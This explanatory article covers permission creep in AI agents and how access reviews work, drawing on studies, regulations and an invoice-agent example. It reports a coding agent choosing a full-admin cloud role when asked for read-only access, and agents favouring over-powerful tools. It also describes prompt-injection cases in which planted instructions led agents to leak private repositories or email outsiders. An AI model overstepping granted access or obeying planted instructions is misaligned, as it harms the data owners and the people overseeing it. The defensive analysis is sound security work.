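# Permission creep and access recertification for AI agents

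## Permissions, least privilege and how an access review works

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of permissions that an identity holds but no longer needs. An identity is the account or other record by which a computer system recognises a person or program. Employees build up unneeded permissions when they change roles and keep their old access. The usual remedy is access recertification, or access review, in which someone periodically goes through a list of existing access and confirms or revokes each item. AI agents now reach many of the same systems through access controls that organisations designed for people and conventional software.

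An AI agent combines a large language model with tools, credentials and an objective, and chooses for itself which actions to take. The tools are functions outside the model, such as a database query, a file operation or a call to a web service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses them. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call, a host program executes the call, and the result can feed into the model's next step. Every call that reads, writes, computes or sends something outside the model counts as a tool invocation, so even a harmless lookup needs authorisation.

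### Permissions, credentials and effective authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) develops the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where many companies keep their source code in separate repositories. A developer gives the assistant a personal access token, a string of characters that it presents to GitHub in place of a password, and then asks it to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository.

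A *permission* is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository. A *role* is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns as a unit. GitHub's repository roles, for instance, run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. A *credential* is what the agent uses to exercise its permissions, in this case the token. The token carries one or more *scopes*, labels that set which operations its bearer may perform. An *entitlement* is any permission, role, group membership or token scope that an organisation records and can assign or revoke. Access reviewers check a list of entitlements, so a single line on the list can cover many permissions.

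If the token is one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens and has the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. The summary needs two read-only tools in one repository.

An agent's *effective authority* is everything it can cause to happen through the credentials and tools it can reach, which may be far more than the official record lists. For example, a tool server, the program that offers tools to the agent, may hold its own credentials or keep tokens from earlier use, and an agent that can call the tool can use them. A valid token establishes who is calling, which is authentication. Authorisation determines whether that caller may perform a particular operation. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request.

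### Least privilege, and why few systems reach it

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the permissions needed to do its job. Very few organisations achieve this, although almost everyone in security accepts the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that run on a repository), of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. The vendor's figure may overstate the excess, because somebody may need an unused permission once a year. But even if half of the unused permissions were needed occasionally, about half of all granted permissions would still be excess.

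Part of the reason is that an agent's needs change faster than its permissions. A token that could only read the one repository would give exactly the access needed for the summary of issues. The developer's next request, to fix a failing build, requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers all of these tasks gives the agent more access than any one of them needs.

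The organisation could instead grant very little and have the agent ask for approval whenever it needs more. This moves the work to users, who mostly say yes. One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, observe that organisations also tend to over-authorise their staff to keep operations running smoothly. Excess permission causes little daily trouble and goes unnoticed because its holders never use most of it.

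An agent can have its own identity or use access that a user delegates to it, and either arrangement can give it more access than it needs. Industry guidance recommends giving the agent a separate account with a specific scope, but a general-purpose agent then needs an account broad enough for every task it might receive. With delegated access, the agent gets some or all of the user's permissions, including those the user has accumulated over the years that the current request doesn't require. Excess access is a risk because agents read text written by outsiders, which can contain malicious instructions. In one reported case, such an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack.

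### The steps of an access review

An access review is supposed to find and remove excess permissions of this kind. *Optimizing Access Recertifications* (Gupta, 2025) describes a cycle that starts with setting the scope. The organisation decides which identities, roles and entitlements to review, how often to review them, and which compliance requirements the review has to meet. A company with the coding assistant above might include everyone with access to its GitHub repositories. It also has to decide whether to include agent accounts and the tokens that developers have created, because reviewers will not see them later if they are left out at this point.

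The company then extracts the entitlement list from each system in scope. This is automatic if the company runs an identity governance platform (software that gathers access data from many systems) with working connectors. Otherwise, staff compile spreadsheets. Baumer and colleagues report that in big organisations, hundreds of reviewers can work through a six-figure number of authorisations. The list contains recorded entitlements, which are not the same as effective authority. For example, it may show that a developer holds the Write role in a repository but omit the assistant whose token grants the same access.

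Someone must now judge each line. In a manager review, line managers check their own team's access. They know what their people do, but may not know what an entitlement with a cryptic technical name permits. In an owner review, application owners understand the system and its privileges well, but often know less about each user's duties. Gupta considers owner reviews particularly suitable for systems with few predefined roles or no structured roles. For sensitive or complicated entitlements, a company may instead ask the owner of the specific role or privilege to review them.

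A company can also start an access review when a merger, a reorganisation or an employee's move to another department changes what access people need, without waiting for the next scheduled review. After a job change, the new manager typically decides which access the employee keeps. Such a review usually covers far fewer entries than a periodic one, and the reviewer knows why it is happening. The governance software must receive notice of the event, for example through a link to the personnel system.

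For each line, the reviewer decides whether the holder keeps the access, keeps a modified version of it, or loses it. It helps to know when and why the access was requested, whether it has been used recently, and whether colleagues in similar jobs have it, but many reviewers see none of this. Revoking access that somebody needs interrupts work for a short time, while confirming access that nobody needs leaves a security risk in place. Reviewers get complaints about the interruption but normally hear nothing about the risk, which gives them a reason to approve when in doubt. Approving entitlements without judging whether they are needed is called *rubber-stamping*, and in practice reviews remove little access.

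After a reviewer decides to revoke access, an administrator or an automated process still has to remove the entitlement in the target system, unless the access expires at a set time. If the governance platform isn't connected to that system, the decision becomes a request to the system's owner, who may not act on it for weeks. Removing a role from an agent's account does not necessarily disable every credential the agent can access. Even direct revocation takes time to take full effect, because systems may cache tokens and requests already under way can complete.

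In the last step, the company keeps records of the results as evidence for the auditor. Auditors often check whether it made the corrections on time. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers* (2025), a self-assessment form for the payment card data security standard, gives a fair idea of how such a check works. For reviews of user accounts, the assessor examines policies and procedures, interviews the responsible staff, and examines the documented results of periodic reviews. The assessor doesn't judge again whether a given person needed a given entitlement, so a manager who approved the whole list without thought could produce much the same paperwork as one who considered every line.

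### What the rules require, and how often

PCI DSS is one of the more exact rules on when access reviews must happen. Under requirement 7.2.4, a company must review all user accounts and their access privileges, including those of outside vendors, at least once every six months. It must correct inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Requirement 7.2.5.1 covers application and system accounts, which programs use. The company sets the review frequency for these accounts through a documented risk analysis. Both requirements became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

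Neither requirement mentions AI agents. As worded, 7.2.5.1 would cover an agent with its own application account, which would therefore have no fixed review interval. An agent working through an employee's token would be reviewed only if the review of that employee's account included tokens. In June, Malone (2026) used the council's blog to announce a request for comments on version 4.0.1, so the wording may change.

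European financial firms also have fixed intervals. The detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, require an "update of access rights" whenever changes are necessary, and at least once a year for ordinary systems and every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Although the required step is an "update" rather than a "review", a firm can hardly update access rights without checking them. The same article requires firms to withdraw access without undue delay once it is no longer necessary, so waiting for the next scheduled update is not enough.

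German banks used to have a second set of review intervals in the MaRisk, the minimum requirements for risk management that the financial supervisor BaFin issues. According to BaFin's comparison of the old and new wording, banks had to review particularly critical IT permissions, such as those of administrators, at least every six months, important ones at least yearly, and all others at least every three years. The current version, BaFin's *MaRisk vom 30.06.2026* (2026), no longer has these intervals in the section on organisational structure, where they used to appear, and older guides that quote them are out of date. According to the cover letter, BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), the revision moves towards principles without generally lowering requirements, and BaFin will still recognise practices that banks built on the old explanations. A bank may therefore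 keep its old review schedule, but if it falls under DORA it must also meet the EU intervals.

HIPAA, the US law on health data, is much vaguer. *§ 164.308* (2021), published by the US health department (HHS), requires policies to "establish, document, review, and modify" a user's right of access, but sets no interval for reviews. The provision is also "addressable". Under the general rules in the current eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, an organisation must implement an addressable provision if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise it must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure where reasonable. The rule covers software too, since eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* limits access to persons "or software programs" with granted rights. HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025, but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative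 Sources”* (2026) reports that the final rule is no longer on the department's current agenda and has been delayed until at least July 2027.

Gupta groups HIPAA with PCI DSS and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the US law on corporate financial reporting, as rules that require access reviews at specific intervals, usually every six months or every year. The HIPAA regulation sets no such interval. Gupta's remark is probably best read as a description of what companies and their auditors do, for SOX as well as HIPAA. The SOX duty Gupta describes is to maintain internal controls over financial reporting, including controls on user access. Gupta also lists ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as requiring periodic control of access, but gives no interval.

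Many companies review some or all access every quarter, largely by choice, since none of the fixed intervals above is shorter than six months. One reason is risk. Gupta recommends quarterly reviews for administrators and financial systems, half-yearly reviews for moderate risks and yearly reviews for the rest. Another reason, according to Baumer and colleagues, is low participation. Reviews are usually mandatory only once a year, but some organisations run them quarterly in the hope of not failing because too few people take part. The extra reviews go to the same managers, who do not regard reviewing access as their real job, and the workload is large enough that an organisation may not finish one review before the next begins.

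## What permission creep is and how agents accumulate permissions

Permission creep is the growth of an agent's excess permissions over time. If G is the set of permissions an agent holds at a given time and N is the set its current tasks need, the excess permissions are those in G but not in N. Much of the excess that access reviewers look for builds up after an account comes into use. An agent that holds ten permissions and needs ten may still hold three it doesn't need and lack three it does, so comparing the sizes of G and N isn't enough to identify the excess.

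The excess grows when somebody grants a permission the agent doesn't need, or when a need ends and the permission stays. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, calls the second case "overextension of delegated authority". The user grants nothing new, but the old grant remains available after the conditions behind it have changed.

Granting an agent too much access at the start is a different problem from permission creep. An agent that starts with administrator rights and keeps the same rights and tasks for a year has far too much access, but no creep. A more careful initial grant would fix that excess but would not stop permissions from accumulating later.

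Creep also differs from privilege escalation, in which an attacker obtains authority that nobody meant to give, typically through a software flaw. With creep, every grant was approved by someone entitled to approve it. Terminology for agents is not settled, though. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "capability creep" for an attack in which a chain of individually authorised tool calls takes an agent from minimal privilege to full access. Ordinary creep can also help an attacker. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that permissions a user approved for harmless tasks can later let a malicious action through without asking the user again.

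Permission creep is also different from growth in the number of identities. A company that goes from ten agents to a hundred, each with exactly the access it needs, has more to review but no excess access. tianpan.co's *AI Agent Permission Creep*, a practitioner's blog post, cites a ratio of 82 non-human identities to every human one in the average enterprise. Even if that ratio is right, it doesn't show how much of their access is excess. A company that stops using an agent but leaves its account open adds to both problems, because the account still has to be reviewed and all of its permissions are now excess.

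### Creep within a single task

Permission creep can happen in minutes. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through a task in which an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, with one permission for each step. It counts one unit for each permission that the agent could use at a step but does not need there.

If the agent receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it holds two unneeded permissions at each of the three steps, for a total of six units. If it receives each permission when it first needs it but keeps it afterwards, it holds zero unneeded permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three. If each permission expires at the end of its step, the total is zero. The first total is twice the second because it includes three additional units from permissions granted too early. Permissions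 kept too long account for three units in both.

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps. Granting permissions only when needed halved the average exposure, from 26 units to 13, compared with granting everything the task needed at the start. It did not reduce creep, because permissions left over after their last use accounted for 13 units in both cases. Yu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, and the zero creep they report for expiring permissions follows from the design, so these numbers illustrate a way to measure creep and do not estimate how much occurs in practice.

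In a separate test, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, chose the agent's tools in one simulated mail task. After sending an approved message, the agent received a planted instruction to send another to an outside recipient. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three in which it had expired.

Yu and colleagues apply "creep" only to permissions that once had a use. The wider definition above also counts permissions that somebody adds later and the agent never needs, because these also add to the excess.

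### How permissions build up

Agents often accumulate permissions when someone fixes an access-denied error by granting more access than the agent needed. The research on this behaviour predates AI agents and concerns human administrators. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) found that administrators commonly work around denials by trial and error, and that 38.1% of the fixes in cases collected from online forums and mailing lists granted too much access.

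*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) tested one explanation for over-granting, which is that error messages are too vague. In the study, 32 professional administrators worked on six real problems with a file server and a database. Half of them saw the software's original log messages, and the other half saw messages that stated who lacked which permission on what. The first group produced 27 fixes that granted too much, and the second group produced one. In one of the problems, a database user lacked one rather obscure privilege, and half of the administrators with the original messages solved it by granting all privileges on the table. Some of them said afterwards that they would have granted only the necessary privilege if they had seen the better message.

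Much of the over-granting therefore seems to come from people not knowing which permission is missing, a problem software makers can fix. Nobody has repeated the experiment with people who configure agents, but a developer whose agent reports only "permission denied" faces the same choice under the same pressure. Agents can also over-grant access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which an employee asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automatic check stopped it.

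Agents also accumulate permissions through grants for one-off tasks. *Lingering Authority* (2026) traces a coding agent that has to copy a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent needs access to the second file only until that step is finished, and the system in the paper then revokes it. In an ordinary deployment, someone would have to notice that the work was over. The personnel department records when an employee changes jobs, but the end of an agent's one-off task usually leaves no such record, and the person who requested the access already has the result. tianpan.co describes the same pattern over months, with each integration adding a scope and nobody writing a ticket to remove the one added six months ago.

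Coarse scopes make each of these grants larger. For example, the coding assistant's classic GitHub token gives it access to far more tools and repositories than it needs to summarize issues. This access is excessive from the day the developer creates the token, and it turns into creep because the scope has no fixed list of repositories. Each time the developer joins another project, the assistant's access grows with no change to the token and no new entry under the assistant's name.

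A narrower scope would have to change with almost every request. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that nobody can know the right permissions before the user has stated the task. Organisations settled for roles for human staff because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) puts it, "no one could re-provision a human principal for every task". Agents mostly use the roles and scopes that resulted from that compromise.

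### Approvals that turn into standing permissions

Users can refuse unnecessary access, but they rarely do. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In August 2026, the company gave a newer figure of 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

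In a more telling experiment, which Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers in a coding study each saw one prompt in which a clearly dangerous command had replaced the real one. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result in support of the automatic approval mode it was introducing. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit. Users do push back on some questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

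Approving a single action grants no lasting permission. Permission creep begins when a user tires of the prompts and creates a rule that allows a whole class of actions from then on. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad in practice, because a Python program can do nearly everything a shell command can. In the automatic mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

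How fast permissions accumulate depends on how the software saves approvals. Zhang and colleagues had four coding agents work through ordinary tasks and approved whatever each task required. They then measured the share of later actions that could run without approval, counting only actions that would have needed it at the outset. Goose saves approvals by tool name, and its share was 100% after one task. Gemini CLI saves them by base command, and its share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode match commands more closely and reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks. Some of these actions will be useful in later tasks, so not all of the growth is excess. But clicking "always allow" grants much broader permission in Goose than in Codex, and the button gives users little indication of the difference.

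### Tool servers that change under an existing grant

An agent's access can also grow without any decision by the user or the company. The coding assistant reaches GitHub through a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. GitHub decides which tools the server offers and sometimes changes them. In January, GitHub (2026) replaced its earlier tools for managing projects with three new ones, one of which creates and updates project items. An assistant that loads this set of tools and whose token has the right scope can use the new ones without a new grant. This change consolidated existing tools, so it may not have enabled anything new. But GitHub could add an entirely new function in the same way, and an access reviewer who looked at the token would see no difference.

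A server's maker can also narrow what an agent can reach. In 2025, GitHub's server switched on all groups of tools by default. A 2026 version loads only a default selection when the user doesn't specify any groups. Users can restrict the server further, to individual tools. An example configuration from GitHub (2025) lists two, one for reading files and one for reading issues. Since January 2026, the server has also hidden tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit.

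These settings usefully reduce what the agent can do through that server, but they don't change the token. An agent that can read the token from a settings file and run shell commands could use it without going through the tool server. A company that counts only the visible tools will therefore underestimate the agent's effective authority.

### Why permissions rarely go away by themselves

People who grant access have the same incentive as reviewers who approve when in doubt, because a missing permission stops work at once and an excess one causes no visible trouble. Shen, Shan and Zhou point out in *Multiview*, a second paper on access denials, that administrators have to restore legitimate access quickly but may discover an over-grant only after somebody has exploited it.

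An agent's planning doesn't correct for permission creep. Parkinson and colleagues observe that tool interfaces rarely show an agent the downsides of the authority it already has, so it has no reason to give up any of it. Agents may even choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

Some pressures work against permission creep. A language model has to process the description of every tool it is offered, so surplus tools cost money and can make it choose worse. GitHub recommends enabling only the tools that are needed, partly for this reason. Excess permissions on human accounts don't have these visible effects, but a developer can avoid them in an agent by hiding the surplus tools and leaving the permissions in place. Users also become less willing to grant permissions when agents have made mistakes, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a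 user study. The same study found that people still give agents more access than necessary, so this caution evidently doesn't go far enough, and it may weaken as agents make fewer mistakes.

### An accounts-payable agent over one year

In a hypothetical example, a company sets up an agent in January to process supplier invoices. The company gives it six permissions, all of which it needs: to read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier records, to create draft entries in the accounting system, and to post messages to the finance team.

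In February, the auditors want last year's invoices compared with the contracts. The agent gets read access to the contract archive and to old invoices, finishes the job in March, and keeps both permissions.

In May, the agent fails to attach a scanned invoice to an entry. It is the end of the month and the error message shows only that access was denied, so the administrator assigns the agent the role that human clerks have. The role adds seven permissions, but the agent needs only the one for attaching files. The other six include permissions to change suppliers' bank details and to release payments.

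Over the summer, the company moves its supplier records to a new system. The agent has to read them there, but the only available scope covers both reading and writing. The agent's access to the old system stays open in case somebody needs to look something up. In September, the new system's vendor adds a function for exporting the whole supplier list and includes it in the same scope.

In November, an employee asks the agent to chase suppliers for missing credit notes and clicks "always allow" when prompted to let it email outside addresses. This task ends in December. By then, another program has taken over matching invoices with purchase orders and delivery records, so the agent no longer needs to read the orders or the delivery records.

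| End of | Permissions held | Needed | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| March | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| June | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| September | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| December | 19 | 5 | 14 |

Six of the 14 excess permissions once had a purpose: those for the two archives, the old supplier system, purchase orders, delivery records and outside email. The other eight never had one. The agent ends the year with three times as many permissions as it had at the beginning, although it does less. Each decision along the way was defensible, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement.

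The danger depends on which permissions an agent combines, not just how many it has. Parkinson and colleagues highlight the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, which lets a malicious instruction make an agent leak that data. The invoice agent has read both supplier records and outsiders' emails since January, so adding one permission in November, to send outside email, completed the combination. The clerk's role is more dangerous still, because it lets an agent that reads invoices from strangers change a bank account number and then release a payment to it.

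### How much excess remains in the long run

Whether creep levels off depends on how quickly a company removes excess compared with how quickly it arises. Let E be the number of excess permissions that a company's agents hold at the start of a quarter, r the share of them that the company removes during the quarter, and a the number of permissions that newly become excess in that time. Then:

E(next) = (1 − r)E + a

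The excess stops growing when removals equal additions, that is, when rE = a. The steady state is therefore a/r.

Suppose that nine permissions become unnecessary every quarter at each of two companies. The invoice agent gained 14 excess permissions in a year, or 3.5 per quarter, so two or three similar agents would produce about nine. If the first company removes 5% of its excess permissions each quarter, the total settles at 9/0.05 = 180. If the second removes 50%, the total settles at 9/0.5 = 18. The first company ends up with ten times as many excess permissions, even though permissions become unnecessary at the same rate in both.

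The difference takes time to build up. Starting from zero, a company has about 17 excess permissions after a year if it removes half each quarter, about 33 if it removes 5%, and 36 if it removes none. After five years, the company that removes 5% has about 115 and is still well short of its steady state. A process that removes very little can therefore look tolerable for the first year or two, which is about as long as many companies have been running agents.

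A single big clean-up helps only temporarily, because it changes neither a nor r. If the 5% company removed all of its excess at once and then carried on as before, its excess would return to 90, half of its steady state, in about three and a half years. In the long run, preventing excess works as well as removing it, since halving a has the same effect as doubling r.

The model is crude. It treats permission to release payments the same as permission to read an old archive, and it leaves out the harm of removing a permission an agent still needs. It also assumes that r is constant, but people probably remove the obvious cases first and struggle with the rest, in which case the real total would settle above a/r. The value of a will also rise if the company keeps adding agents.

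### How well creep in agents is documented

There is good evidence that agents hold excess permissions and that the mechanisms above operate, but very little on how fast the excess grows in real deployments. Measuring that growth would require recording what the same agents hold and what they need at several points in time. It is hard to establish even what an agent holds. Yu and colleagues note that an investigator may have to reconstruct its reachable permissions from active tokens, policy settings, delegated credentials and cached sessions. Logs help only partly in establishing what an agent needs, because they show what it used, which is not quite the same.

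Anthropic's figure for standing shell rules is the closest thing to field data over time. It shows that the share of users with at least one such rule rose during 2026, but it doesn't follow individual users, so the rise could come from new users who create a rule on their first day or from existing users who accumulate rules. The test by Zhang and colleagues does track accumulation, over as many as 64 tasks, but under controlled conditions and with every approval granted. The high rates of over-privilege in cloud identities and GitHub workflows are snapshots, so they can't distinguish creep from permissions that were excessive from the start.

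Many claims about agents in particular come from one-off surveys. A post on tianpan.co cites a 2026 survey of 205 security chiefs and architects, in which 70% said that their organisations give AI systems more access than a human in the same role would have. Organisations with over-privileged AI reported a security incident rate of 76%, against 17% for those that enforced least privilege. The post presents this as a 4.5-fold difference, but the comparison doesn't show that cutting permissions would cut incidents by about that much.

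The survey can't support that conclusion. Companies that use AI heavily probably have both more excess permissions and more opportunities for something to go wrong. Those that enforce least privilege are likely to be better at security in general. The incident may also come first, since a company that has just had one looks for excess permissions and finds them. Excess access very likely makes some incidents worse, as the attack on the GitHub user's private repositories shows. To measure its overall effect, researchers would have to reduce the permissions of some agents, leave comparable ones alone, and count the incidents in both groups.

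## What access reviews achieve for human users

An access review removes some share of a company's excess permissions, the quantity r in the model above. This share is hard to measure because it requires knowing which permissions were excess, and companies hold reviews to find that out. There is also little research on the subject, and much of it comes from a small group of authors linked to the University of Regensburg and Nexis, a German company that sells review software.

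### When a review counts as an improvement

Baumer and colleagues define the problem formally. They compare the permissions people hold with the permissions they should hold under the organisation's security policy. Each pairing of a person with a permission then falls into one of four groups:

| | Granted | Not granted |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missing permission |
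| Not needed | False positive (FP), an excess permission | True negative (TN) |

In this definition a review can only revoke. A correct revocation turns a false positive into a true negative, and a mistaken one turns a true positive into a false negative. The main aim is to lower the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of granted permissions that are excess:

FDR = FP / (TP + FP)

A reviewer could bring this rate down to zero by revoking everything except one permission that was certainly needed, but then hardly anyone could work. Baumer and colleagues therefore add *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of needed permissions that people hold and the share of unneeded permissions that they don't hold.

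BA = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

A review improves access if it lowers the false discovery rate without lowering balanced accuracy. It solves the problem if it brings the false discovery rate to zero on the same condition.

Suppose the members of a department hold 160 permissions, 80 of which are excess, and another 232 possible pairings of person and permission are neither needed nor held. The false discovery rate is 50%, and balanced accuracy is ½ × (80/80 + 232/312), or 87.2%. A reviewer revokes 60 of the excess permissions and, by mistake, eight needed ones. The false discovery rate falls to 20/92, or 21.7%. Balanced accuracy rises to ½ × (72/80 + 292/312), or 91.8%, so the review counts as an improvement despite the eight mistakes.

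Balanced accuracy gives a mistaken revocation much more weight than a correct one. With 80 needed permissions and 312 unneeded ones in this example, one mistake cancels about four correct revocations. The imbalance is far greater in a real company, where most employees don't need most permissions. At the telecommunications company described below, one mistake could cancel about 300 correct revocations. A company that fears attackers more than brief interruptions would be unlikely to accept that rate, so balanced accuracy works better for comparing reviews of the same test data than for judging a real review. It can rarely be calculated for real reviews, because nobody has a complete list of what each employee needs.

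### Five difficulties for reviewers

*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) identified five difficulties with access reviews through interviews: scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* reports that the wider project interviewed 19 security practitioners and surveyed 49. A decade later, Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who described much the same problems.

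If a company reviews 70,000 access entries every quarter, its managers must make 280,000 decisions a year. A single list can mix accounts, roles and individual permissions from many systems.

Baumer and colleagues describe technical complexity more broadly, as a lack of knowledge. Entitlement names can be cryptic, and some reviewers don't fully understand what a role is. The knowledge needed for a decision is often split among several people in different departments, or nobody has it any more.

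Exceptional cases are entries that look wrong but aren't. An employee may hold a colleague's permissions while standing in for them, or have temporary access for a test or a training course. To judge such an entry, the reviewer must know the circumstances, which the list seldom contains. Human error causes other mistakes, because people who make many similar decisions by hand sometimes get one wrong even with all the information they need.

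### A telecommunications company's quarterly review

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of one review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) identifies the company as a large telecommunications provider. The company asked 855 reviewers to judge 71,464 permission assignments, which covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 different permissions in 13 application systems.

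| Outcome | Entries | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access kept | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Access revoked | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

The reviewers revoked 1.2% of the entries in this review, the rate for which Baumer and colleagues cite the paper. Groll (2025), in the summary of *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, a dissertation that reprints the paper, reports that 93.9% of the decisions were to keep access. The other 6.1% were not all revocations, because 4.8% of the entries were left undecided for reasons such as a reviewer's illness or technical trouble.

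How much access a review removes depends on how the company treats undecided entries. In a case like this one, a company removes 6.1% of permissions if it withdraws every one that no reviewer has confirmed, but 1.2% if it leaves undecided access in place. Reviewers revoked 1.3% of the entries they decided.

### How much of the excess the reviewers removed

An approval rate of 94% proves little on its own, because reviewers should approve nearly all access if nearly all of it is right. Writing as a practitioner, Schira (2018) notes in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* that very few removals can mean either extremely good controls or tired reviewers. Schira expects reviews to find relatively little where software automatically grants and withdraws access based on personnel records.

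Telling these explanations apart requires an independent estimate of how much access is excess. Baumer and colleagues asked their ten experts what share of permissions is excess in medium-sized and large organisations. The answers averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

Dividing the revocation rate by the excess rate gives the largest share of the excess that a review could have removed. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every revocation was correct. If 22.8% of the company's 71,464 permissions were unneeded, the excess was about 16,300 permissions, and the 887 revocations removed at most 5% of it. That would have lowered the excess from 22.8% to 21.8% of the company's permissions. Even if the company had also withdrawn all the undecided access, it would have removed at most 27% of the excess.

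The result depends heavily on the experts' estimate. The table shows the limits for that estimate, for values one standard deviation above and below it, and for a company with much cleaner access.

| Excess before the review | Largest share removed by revoking 1.2% | Largest share removed by revoking 6.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 29.2% | 4% | 21% |
| 22.8% | 5% | 27% |
| 16.4% | 8% | 37% |
| 5.0% | 25% | 100% |

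If the 887 revocations removed half of the excess permissions, only about 2.5% of the company's permissions could have been excess. The experts' average would then be about nine times too high for this company, which is a large error but not impossible.

Combining the two sources has several weaknesses. The experts gave an opinion about organisations in general, and nobody measured the excess at the telecommunications company. Six of the ten experts were consultants, who may see more companies with access problems than companies without them. All ten worked in Germany, and Baumer and colleagues found them through personal and professional contacts. The company's figure comes from a single review, and because the company reviews access every quarter, earlier reviews may already have removed the obvious cases. In *From Research to Practice*, an article on the Nexis website, Baumer (2026) presents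 the 1.2% alongside the 22.8% without these caveats.

Still, the review removed only a small part of the excess, even allowing for fairly large errors in the estimate. If the excess were half what the experts estimated, the reviewers would have removed at most 11% of it.

Excess can stay constant even when reviews remove few permissions. If the company had a constant 22.8% excess and removed 887 permissions a quarter, about 887 permissions, or 1.2% of the total, became excess each quarter. The number would be higher if the company also removed excess permissions outside reviews. A quarterly review like this may therefore keep a company's excess high but stable, as in the earlier example of a company that removes 5% of its excess each quarter.

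### An experiment with known answers

Baumer and colleagues used a fictional department so that they would know which permissions were excess. They asked 102 participants at a German university, mostly students with a background in business informatics and IT security, to act as the head of a marketing department with three teams. Participants received a one-page description of each team's work, with a warning about the consequences of both excess and missing permissions. Each participant then reviewed 160 permissions in a commercial review program. Half were excess, and the description contained enough information to decide every case.

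The participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 34. One group saw two neutral buttons, one to approve access and one to remove it. The second group saw "approve" preselected on every line, and the third saw "remove" preselected. Participants could change any preselected answer.

| | No default | "Approve" preselected | "Remove" preselected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permissions approved | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
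| Average time in minutes | 26 | 19 | 21 |
| False discovery rate afterwards | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Balanced accuracy afterwards | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Excess permissions removed, of 80 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Needed permissions removed, of 80 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

The last two rows are approximate and follow from the average number of revocations and the balanced accuracy in each group.

Nearly all participants improved the department's access. Before the review, the false discovery rate was 50% and balanced accuracy was 87.2%, and only three of the 102 participants failed to improve on both. On average they removed about three quarters of the excess, compared with probably 5% at most for the telecommunications company's reviewers. But the participants had clear instructions, a short list and no colleagues who would complain about losing access.

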